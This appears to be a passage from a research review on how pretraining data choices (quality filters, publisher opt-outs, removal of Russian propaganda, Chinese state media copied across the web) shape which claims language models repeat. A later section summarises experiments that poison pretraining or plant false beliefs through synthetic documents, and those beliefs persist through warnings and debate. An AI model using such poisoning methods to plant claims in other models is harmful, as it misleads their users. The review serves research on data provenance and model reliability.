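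Both answers in that test are correct in their own countries, so the model has to work out where a fact applies, not which source is wrong. A test of trust would need labelled sources that contradict each other about the same fact, followed by a question with no label, and no one appears to have published such a test.

MeCo would be a convenient starting point because Gao and colleagues have released their models, data and code. A researcher could adapt the earlier design for telling the two kinds of learner apart by adding conflicting claims about invented food additives to the part of the training text labelled with addresses. In each dispute, one claim would carry medical sites' addresses and the other would carry forums' addresses. After the cooldown, the researcher would ask the model about the additives without including an address. If the model favoured the claims with medical addresses,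 and its preference switched when the addresses were swapped, that would be evidence of implicit deference. If the preference also appeared when random codes replaced the addresses, the model must have learned it from the sites' other pages and not from their names.

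## What happens when real websites are removed or reweighted

Before they consider labels, developers decide which websites to train on and how much weight to give each one. They usually judge these decisions by scores on standard tests. As a result, many experiments measure how the choice of websites affects what a model knows, but very few measure how it affects which source the model believes.

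### How developers choose a mixture

Developers originally set the proportions by hand. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it gave Wikipedia extra weight because it considered Wikipedia high quality. Many developers now use a classifier to score web pages for quality and keep the highest-scoring pages. Others train many small "proxy" models on different mixtures and use the results to predict the best mixture for a large model. Olmo 3's developers combined quality scores with proxy models and set the proportions of their web text by topic.

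*SwaFlow* (2026), a paper on research models that use Olmo 3's corpus, gives the full breakdown.

| Source | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.07% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.57% |
| Code | 6.89% |
| Mathematics from the web | 2.56% |
| Preprints of scientific papers | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

Forums have no separate row because they are counted as web pages, but *Organize the Web* allows a rough estimate of their share. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, and applied them to 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of it, question-and-answer forums 0.8%, academic writing 2.7%, and "knowledge articles" (neutral reference texts like Wikipedia's) 3.6%. If Olmo 3's web pages had the same proportions, its whole mixture would be about 7% forum text,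 3% reference articles and 16% scientific writing. Olmo 3's quality filtering must have changed these figures somewhat, but the forum share is almost certainly many times larger than the 0.04% from Wikipedia.

Other developers disclose less. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups encyclopedias, news and articles under "Etc.", so outsiders cannot work out how much encyclopedia text the model was trained on.

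### Predicting the best mixture with small models

The best-known method that uses proxy models is RegMix, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *REGMIX*, tested on 17 parts of the Pile, a research corpus with hand-set proportions. They trained 512 tiny models of 1 million parameters, each on a different random mixture, and measured each model's loss on held-out web text. They then fitted a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture. In its simplest form, this is

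$$y = \omega_0 + \omega_1 x_1 + \dots + \omega_{17} x_{17} + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the loss, each *x* is one source's share of the mixture, each *ω* is the estimated effect of that source, and *ε* is the error. A second version used decision trees, which can capture interactions between sources. Its predicted ranking of 64 larger models, with 1 billion parameters each, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.88 for the simple version. Liu and colleagues then used the regression to predict the loss for many random mixtures, and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss to get the recommended mixture.

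| | Set by hand | Web pages only | RegMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 14.2% | 100% | 87% |
| Wikipedia | 11.7% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer forums) | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Medical papers and abstracts | 24.3% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Chat logs about Ubuntu software | 0.9% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Average test score | 45.1 | 46.8 | 47.3 |

RegMix gave four times as much weight to chat logs about an operating system as to Wikipedia. The difference can't be due to credibility, because the regression contains information only about whether training on a source helps a model predict web text, not about whether the source's claims are true.

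Liu and colleagues also compared the test scores of the 64 larger models with how well each model predicted held-out text from each source. Models that predicted web text well tended to get high scores, and the relationship was weaker for Wikipedia text. This makes web text a better gauge of a model's general ability, perhaps because it covers so many subjects. The comparison does not establish how much of each source to include in the training data, nor does it show that a model learns less from a page of Wikipedia than from an average web page.

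The web-only model is more direct evidence, since it scored higher than the model with hand-set proportions. But the hand-set mixture also differed in many other ways, such as its large shares of scientific papers, patents and code. The individual runs have the same problem. One model with 17.7% Wikipedia text averaged 45.8 and another with 2% averaged 47.6, but the first also had 19% code and 11% European Parliament proceedings, and the second had twice as much web text. No run removed Wikipedia alone, and even the web-only corpus probably contained plenty of text that other sites had copied from Wikipedia.

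Methods of this kind can also recommend different mixtures depending on the size of the proxy model. DoReMi, an earlier method, recommended 67% web text with a proxy of 280 million parameters and less than 20% with one of 1 billion. RegMix's recommendations were similar for proxies with 1 million and 60 million parameters, but Liu and colleagues did not check whether its predicted rankings hold for models with more than 1 billion parameters.

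### What quality filters do to forums and encyclopedias

Wettig and colleagues adapted RegMix to choose proportions for their topics and formats instead of for whole collections. The proportions it chose depended heavily on the benchmark. Optimising for MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8% of the mixture. Optimising for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to an everyday description, reduced academic writing to 1.9% and raised tutorials to 20.2%. They conclude that "data quality" depends on which tasks a developer cares about.

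They also measured how two widely used quality filters change the mix of formats, although the filters score each page separately and have no target for how common each format should be. The FineWeb-Edu filter estimates a page's educational value, and the DCLM filter estimates how closely a page resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
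|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Average test score | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |

One filter roughly halves the share of comment sections and the other raises it by half, yet the test scores differ by less than a point. The difference in shares could matter a great deal for a disputed claim. In the earlier example of a learner that only counts claims, suppose for simplicity that knowledge articles always say MSG does not cause headaches, while comment sections discuss the question 0.3 times as often and agree 30% of the time. With the shares in the table, the learner would give "MSG does not cause headaches" a probability of 71% before filtering, 94% with FineWeb-Edu and 75% with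 DCLM. The example ignores all other formats, but it shows how a developer could change a model's answer to a medical question by choosing between two filters with similar scores.

Much of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. Wettig and colleagues matched the filter's proportions of each but picked the pages at random, and got 84% of the filter's improvement in average score. The same test on the DCLM filter gave only 35%, so its benefit depends more on which pages it selects within each topic and format.

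### When publishers opt out

In an early set of experiments, reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues removed parts of the Pile one at a time and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. Varied sources such as web pages and books contributed most to performance. Specialised text helped with questions in its own field, but sometimes less than general web text did.

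A more recent test removed real websites at their owners' request. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Since mid-2023, many large publishers have used it to block AI companies. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages selected with the filter of the same name. They removed every document from any site that, as of January 2025, blocked at least one crawler on a list that included those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The BBC, the *New York Times*, WebMD and Stack Exchange were among the sites that had opted out.

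This removed 8% of the tokens but hardly changed the mix of topics and formats, though news and science lost some share and personal blogs gained some. Fan and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. A third model's training text also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4% of the tokens.

| Training text | Average on ten tests |
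|---|---|
| All websites | 42.5 |
| Without sites that opted out | 42.8 |
| Without those sites or the 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 |

Removing the publishers barely changed the average score, but these tests could easily have missed a loss of knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers per question, all three models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. The average rose slightly after the opt-outs only because of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. The WinoGrande score rose from 52.2 to 57.5, but guessing gives 50%, so the gain may be mostly noise. On the other nine tests, the model trained without the opted-out sites scored 0.3 points lower on average.

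On Pinocchio, a set of questions about different kinds of factual knowledge, the model trained without the opted-out sites did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims that people had altered to mislead a model. The second result is the closest these experiments come to testing trust, because a model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere to reject an altered claim. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models do this. But they did not isolate the effect of newspapers on these questions, and when they later restored publishers to the training text one group at a time, medical sites made the biggest difference on Pinocchio.

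In that later experiment, they took a model trained without the opted-out sites and continued training it on the same kind of text, with or without one group of the missing publishers. The medical group included the journal publishers BioMed Central and JAMA Network, and popular health sites such as WebMD and Healthline. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the model scored 63.0% with the medical sites and 61.4% without them on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. On Pinocchio's questions about public health and science, it scored 46.9% with them and 44.5% without. Both gains are larger than the variation among the models without medical sites. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, adding the medical sites did not improve the PubMedQA score.

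The medical sites may have had a larger effect than the news sites just because they contributed more text, about 10 billion tokens compared with about 1 billion, so it is too early to conclude that medical publishers matter more. The experiment also can't separate the effect of journals from that of popular health sites, which a reader might trust much more or less than journals.

### Copies that stay in the corpus

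Removing a website leaves some of its text in the corpus, as in the example of Mayo Clinic's copied page. To measure how much, Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a page from one of three sites, before and after removing the sites that had opted out.

| Site | Matching documents before | Matching documents after |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% |
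| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Documents that matched the *New York Times* were still about three-quarters as common as before. Many were copies on other sites, including a personal blog that had republished an article about a quantum computing laboratory. Medical Xpress often republishes text from other sources, such as a Stanford press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, so the same words remained available elsewhere. A match can also come from text that a site only quotes, such as a passage from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a Stack Exchange answer.

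Republication probably explains why removing news publishers did so little harm. Fan and colleagues found no drop on Pinocchio's questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, even without the 1,158 publishers. They also wrote 1,000 questions about facts from *New York Times* articles. The model trained on all websites answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% without the opted-out sites and 27.3% when news publishers were also removed. Guessing would give 25%, and with 1,000 questions, differences this small could be chance. GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 89.8% correctly without seeing the articles.

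The surviving copies may also carry another site's name, as Beacon's copy of Mayo Clinic's answer did. If a newspaper's own site is removed, a model could therefore learn the newspaper's claims almost as well as before but treat the newspaper as less reliable, or treat a blog that copied it as more reliable. Fan and colleagues did not test for either effect.

### What test scores cannot show

Standard tests measure how often a model gives the one accepted answer to each question. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and an encyclopedia and a forum disagree on 20 of them. If the encyclopedia is right about all 20, a model that switches from the forum's answers to the encyclopedia's gains two percentage points, about as much as the medical sites added. If each source is right about ten, the switch changes all 20 answers but leaves the score the same. A result such as 42.5 against 42.8 therefore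 gives almost no evidence of whose claims the model repeats.

No one appears to have published an ablation that removes forums, Wikipedia or expert websites from the pretraining data and then tests the model on claims where the removed source disagreed with others. Researchers would need such a test to find out how removing a source changes what the model believes. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, published in August 2026, reports that writing with a lot of dialogue had an outsized influence on a model's ability to reason about social situations. This finding provides little evidence about which claims the model accepts.

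The nearest evidence on opinions comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, who compared the political content of training text with the answers of models trained on it. They studied three model families whose training data did not overlap and used other language models to classify samples of the documents. In every training set, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to 1. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they calculated the stance of the training text as

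$$S = \frac{\text{supporting documents} - \text{opposing documents}}{\text{supporting documents} + \text{opposing documents}}$$

The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 policy statements, and collected 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and repeating every prompt. The stances in the models' answers correlated with those in the text at 0.88, and most of the models already had similar stances before post-training.

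The correlation is what one would expect if models repeat the most common position, but the study was not an ablation. The stances in the pretraining corpora were very similar, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between policy issues, not between mixtures. It also does not show which websites the models learned their positions from, because a newspaper article, a blog post and a forum post each count as one document.

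### Whose writing counts as high quality

A quality filter can exclude some groups' writing more than others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the type of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favoured web pages that resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books, and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to pass. The filter's scores also did not correspond to how factual news sources were or how much acclaim books had received, so the filter was not simply sacrificing fairness to gain accuracy.

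This may be a case of testimonial injustice, the denial of deserved credit mentioned earlier. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the best-known account of it in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. Fricker also describes how prejudice can silence people earlier, when nobody asks them what they know. Filtering is more like this earlier silencing than the trial, because the rejected student's article is excluded from the training text before it can have any effect on the model.

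The comparison is inexact because a classifier has no attitude towards poor or rural students, and its designers may never have thought about them. Whether this still counts as testimonial injustice depends on whether the wrong requires a prejudiced person or only an undeserved and predictable loss of credibility for a group. Either way, some people's knowledge is less likely to reach the model, for reasons unrelated to its truth. The model's users lose out too, especially on local matters that few other documents cover.

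Developers can reasonably defend filtering because they can't train on everything, much of the raw web is spam, and a random sample produces worse models. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, the FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average score by 2.6 points and the DCLM filter by 3.5. A filter also estimates whether a page is good training material, not whether its author is honest.

A model can only learn claims that are in its training text, so a filter affects whose claims it learns, whatever the developers meant to measure. The need to filter does not justify any particular filter. Wettig and colleagues fixed the share of each topic and format in advance, then used FineWeb-Edu to select the best pages within each group. This raised the average score from 54.2 to 56.2. A developer could protect forums or personal blogs in the same way while still selecting for quality. Protecting writing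 by students from poor districts would be harder, because a page's format does not reveal its author's income, and standard tests would probably not detect the benefit.

### Removing text because of who controls it

Most filters affect the credibility of sources only indirectly, but the Latvian company Tilde made an explicit judgment about a group of sources when it built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training text.

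Bergmanis and colleagues first blocked websites by address, using public and custom blacklists. The blocked sites included Russian state-controlled outlets under European Union sanctions and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. The researchers describe complying with these restrictions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they added a second filter of their own choosing. They used a statistical method to group the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words in them, then deleted the clusters with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

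Their argument for the second filter is based on Russia's limits on speech and doesn't assume that Russian writers are less honest than others. In Russia, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and the law restricts what people can publish about LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects is therefore likely to express the state-approved view much more often than people hold it. Like the guru's followers in Goldman's example, writers who repeat that view add little or no evidence for it, but a model that only counts claims would treat each repetition as separate evidence.

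Removing 5% of the documents could have a large effect on these subjects. For a learner that only counts claims, the effect depends on how much of the Russian text about the war the filter removed. If the filter removed nearly all of it, the model would have to answer Russian questions about the war mainly from what it had learned in other languages.

However, the filter selects documents by subject, regardless of what they say about it. An article by an exiled Russian journalist who opposes the war would probably contain many of the same keywords as a state broadcaster's report, and would be just as likely to end up in a deleted cluster. People who took risks to contradict the official account could lose their influence on the model along with those who repeated it. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may remove social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.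 A filter that distinguished between the two kinds of article would avoid some of this loss, but it would have required Tilde to judge individual claims about the war.

Nobody yet knows whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues lacked the resources to train a comparison model on data that included the deleted text. They also did not test the finished model for political bias, partly because most of its languages have no suitable test. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

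## How one publisher's text reaches a model and changes its answers

Tilde blocked Russian state outlets by web address but still found propaganda in the rest of its Russian text, so a publisher's words can evidently get into a corpus from other websites. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) follows the words of one publisher, the Chinese state, from newspapers into a training corpus and on to the answers of commercial models. Each of its six studies covers only part of the chain from training text to answers, but together they come closer than any other published work to covering all of it.

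China is a useful case because researchers can trace some of the state's influence to particular texts. The central government writes articles and directs newspapers to print them, so the same words appear in many party and commercial papers. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to these government-written texts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. They call the combined collection "state-coordinated media".

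### Finding the text in a training corpus

The first study looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of cleaned web pages with about 189 million Chinese documents. The researchers counted every sequence of five words in each document and compared the lists of counts, *a* and *b*, for two documents:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

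The result is 0 if the documents share no five-word sequence and 1 if their counts are identical. Two documents with 500 different sequences each, 100 of them shared, score 0.2, the researchers' threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of these pairs, one document had copied from the other or both had copied from a third text. The other assistant judged that 95% did.

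About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. However, the 1.64% includes documents on any site that share text with state media, while the Wikipedia share includes only documents hosted on Wikipedia itself. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, so the fairer figure is about 12 times.

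Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or Chinese news website, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents. The list of news sites was incomplete, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. The ten websites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matches were not full reprints. Many pages combined text from several places, and the researchers think more matches come from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet than from direct republication.

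Removing every known government and news site from this corpus would therefore leave nearly nine-tenths of the matching documents in it. Newspaper articles survived their publishers' opt-outs in the same way. The copies also carry misleading cues about their source, since an official phrase on a manufacturer's website gives a model no direct sign that the government wrote it.

### Whether commercial models saw the same text

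Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for text that their models had memorised. The researchers selected the 1,000 20-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases.

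Official language is formulaic, so the models might simply have guessed the endings. To test this, Waight and colleagues looked up how each ten-word opening continued in a sample of the corpus and calculated the entropy of its endings:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of cases with a particular ending, so an opening that always has the same ending has an entropy of zero. Entropy was zero for 44% of the ordinary openings but only 6% of the state ones. Many of the ordinary phrases were website disclaimers, which are even more formulaic than party slogans. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

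Memorisation shows that a model has probably seen a phrase, but not where. A model could have learned a party slogan from a state newspaper or from any of the sites that repeat it.

### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese text:

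- scripted newspaper articles
- unscripted articles from the same group of 46 official and commercial newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- other web text from CulturaX, matched by length only.

They then gave every copy the same post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of the original model, which had received only the post-training. After 6,400 training examples, the model trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall change.

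All three sets of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The stronger effect of scripted news is the best evidence that the state's own words matter. For example, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 examples of ordinary web text both answered that China is an autocracy. The model trained on the same amount of unscripted news denied this and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

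But a single answer can be misleading. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on ordinary web text said yes and added that China has a multi-party system.

The topic matching was also rough, with categories as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so the scripted articles may have contained more praise of leaders simply because they covered different events. This would still be an effect of what the state chose to publish, but not necessarily of its wording.

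The effect also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, and it extended to questions in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. It shrank when the researchers post-trained the model in Chinese instead of English. Commercial post-training covers many languages and is far more extensive, so it might reduce the effect further. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect because the model was trained on the new articles last, and text from late in training tends to have more influence. In ordinary pretraining, the articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

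### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from this text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, because a question in Chinese draws more on Chinese training text. In the fourth study, the researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. The assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

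The figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus on a similar set of questions, with a language model as judge. The fifth study found the same pattern with 952 real user questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The questions about other countries make it unlikely that models are just more positive in Chinese. But several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. That could come from Chinese state media, which often defend friendly governments, or from a wider difference in political outlook between Chinese and English text.

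It is harder to rule out that Chinese writers would describe their own country more favourably than English-language writers do, even without state direction. The audits can't separate this from the effect of state media, but the Llama experiment provides evidence against it, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. The audits also can't rule out that companies' post-training affects the two languages differently.

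### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so each country's media are likely to supply much of the text about its politics in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour it compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

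English might have been an unfair baseline, since English text may be more favorable to free countries, so the researchers repeated the comparison with Spanish and Chinese as baselines. The results were similar, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with the Chinese baseline. When they asked the models about the United States and China in each national language, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. The models therefore don't describe every government more favorably in the languages of less free countries, although they did describe China's somewhat more favorably.

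These checks deal with language better than with culture or politics. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and less democratic, and people there may write about their governments differently for many reasons. The countries also control the media in different ways. India, Türkiye and Turkmenistan are all in the lowest category for press freedom, but they don't necessarily use scripts as China does.

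Censorship makes the comparison especially hard to interpret. A model could favour a government because it was trained on many official articles, or because critics could not publish articles that would have balanced them. Both are effects of state control, but only in the first does a publisher's text change the model's answers.

A smaller study of official vaccine schedules suggests that public health agencies can also influence models, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. The process that spreads propaganda can presumably spread accurate information just as well.

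Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but they argue that the influence of state media on training data explains all six results better than any alternative. The argument is persuasive for China, where they found the text in a corpus, saw signs of it in commercial models and showed that it can change a model's answers. For the other 37 countries, they have only the last of these three kinds of evidence. Nobody outside the companies can train a commercial model without the state's text and compare the answers.

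### Newer models

The commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorisation test and the comparisons between Chinese and English and between countries on newer models, and published the results on a companion website. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89.

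The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases, but completion rates for ordinary web phrases rose too. Larger models memorise more of all kinds of text, so the increase doesn't mean that developers now use more state media.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable to China of nine newer models in both languages. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing a model's answers between languages would miss any influence that made them equally favourable in both. DeepSeek's answers may also reflect post-training under Chinese regulation, whose effects the comparison can't separate from those of pretraining.

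### How much state media is on the web

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured state media in many more languages, but identified it by web address instead of searching for copied text. They collected every page from the websites of known state outlets in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open web corpora for training language models, and found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They count public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as state media, so they report separately how much comes from outlets that a government controls.

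| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media account for a much smaller share of web pages in larger languages: 1.0% in Russian, 0.2% in Chinese and between 0.2% and 0.6% in English, depending on the date of the crawl. The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two teams used different corpora and definitions, so the ratio is not exact, but a large gap would make sense if most official text appears on websites other than state media's own. The figures for smaller languages may therefore also underestimate how much official wording a model's training data contains.

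In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the late rise occurred because independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers, which cut their page counts several-fold, while controlled outlets' pages declined far less. These figures use the 2025 classification of outlets, which, for instance, counts the United States agency behind Voice of America as controlled. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%. Both versions leave out private newspapers that no government controls, so the figures don't mean that governments control 93% of the English news in the corpus.

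The number of articles on each side of a dispute can also be uneven. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from controlled outlets in Russia with 4,066 from controlled outlets in Ukraine. Some of the Russian articles say that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones say that Russia annexed it. A learner that relied only on how often these articles made each claim would mostly repeat the Russian version. In the whole English corpus, articles from encyclopedias and private news media would probably outnumber both groups.

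The team put the articles in the prompt when asking four models about 251 disputed territories, but did not train any models on them. Articles from a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, and its English-language articles had the strongest effect. Pretraining on the same articles could have a different effect.

### Adding chosen claims to the training text

Experiments that add claims to a model's training text can establish cause more clearly than audits can. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They devoted 0.1% of the text to 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts, such as which of two rivers is longer. The added text always supported the same side of each comparison, and in the factual ones that side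 was wrong. After post-training, the models still favoured that side more often than models trained without the added text.

The added 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. Few corpora of this size would contain a million tokens comparing the lengths of two particular rivers, so the added text could easily have made up most of the corpus's material on that question. A publisher could likewise supply most of the text on a narrow subject while contributing very little of the corpus overall.

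Churina and colleagues found that false answers became more common as the share of false training text grew, but the effect also depended on how the question was asked. In one example, the false text called a hockey puck a ball. The model gave the false answer to a fill-in-the-blank question when 10% of the text was false, but to a direct question only when all of it was. With 10% false text, one version of the paper reports average false-answer rates of 5–9% and another reports 21–28%, so the upward trend is more reliable than any particular rate.

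A model might repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues tested this by giving models false claims in three ways: stating them in the prompt, editing the model's parameters directly, and training the model on synthetic documents. Claims in the prompt affected related tasks, but models often abandoned them when challenged. Direct editing worked poorly on all the tests. Models usually kept the claims they learned from documents. Warning these models that they had learned something false and telling them to reason from first principles only slightly reduced their use of the claims. Many of the claims also persisted through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were less robust.

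Models also applied a claim more widely after training on many kinds of document than after training on paraphrases of a single description. If pretraining works the same way, official text might influence a model more when other websites quote it in new contexts than when one newspaper prints it repeatedly. Waight and colleagues did not test this.

### Trusting a source or repeating its message

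Exposure to a message is evidently enough to change a model's answers, since none of these insertion experiments required the model to trust the source. The text that Zhang and colleagues added named no source, and Churina and colleagues spread each false claim across several styles. When Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the sources in their documents looked, it made almost no difference.

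Counting claims may also be enough to explain the results for state media. A learner that did only this would favour China's government more after reading scripted news, and more in Chinese than in English if Chinese text contained more of the government's claims. The Llama experiment provides some evidence that trust in publishers isn't the explanation. The scripted and unscripted articles came from the same group of newspapers, so the newspapers' reputations can't easily account for the difference. It more likely comes from what the scripted articles say or how consistently they say it. Waight and colleagues suggest that consistent phrasing makes a message easier to learn, which would fit the finding that models learn coherent false rules more readily than random errors.

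This is still implicit deference in a broad sense, but there is no evidence that models give the state's claims extra weight because the state makes them. A careful reader who knew about the scripts might treat hundreds of newspapers printing the same article as one source, while a model that only counts claims would count every copy.

Researchers could test for trust in the source itself by training two copies of a model on the same scripted articles, attributed to a state newspaper for one copy and to an independent newspaper for the other. They would then ask both copies questions that named neither newspaper. If the answers were equally favourable to the government, the articles' message alone would explain the effect.

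Copying makes it harder for a model to judge the source. A model that had learned to discount state newspapers could still accept their claims when a company website or blog repeats them. Waight and colleagues describe the result as laundering, because the model then presents the government's message as if it were neutral information. Someone reading a party newspaper can take its owner's interests into account, but someone using a chatbot may get the same words without any sign of where they came from.

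## Which sources finished models prefer

Nobody has published that experiment, but several groups have run a simpler version on finished models. They keep the text the same, change the source it is attributed to, and check whether the model's choice changes. This measures which sources a model prefers, but not where the preference came from.

### Conflicting tables from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues invented all their sources, so a model could not favour one because of something it had read about it. They combined common American newspaper names with fictional places, and added fictional government agencies, random social media usernames and ordinary personal names. They also invented the facts, starting with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities and changing one fact at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables.

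One pair of tables describes Sarah Kim, a small business owner. The table from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986, and the table with no source gives it as 14 August 1987. The measure is the source preference defined earlier, averaged over both orders of the tables.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tables are unlabeled and a model gives the 1986 date 80% when the table containing it comes first and 20% when that table comes second, for an average of 50%. Adding the registry's name to that table raises the figures to 90% and 36%, for an average of 63%. The preference for the registry is 13 points, though the table's position still affects the model's answers far more than its source does.

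The researchers tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All of them preferred a table with any kind of source to one marked as having none. Their combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individual people and social media users last. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to both individual people and social media users. Agreement between the models' rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

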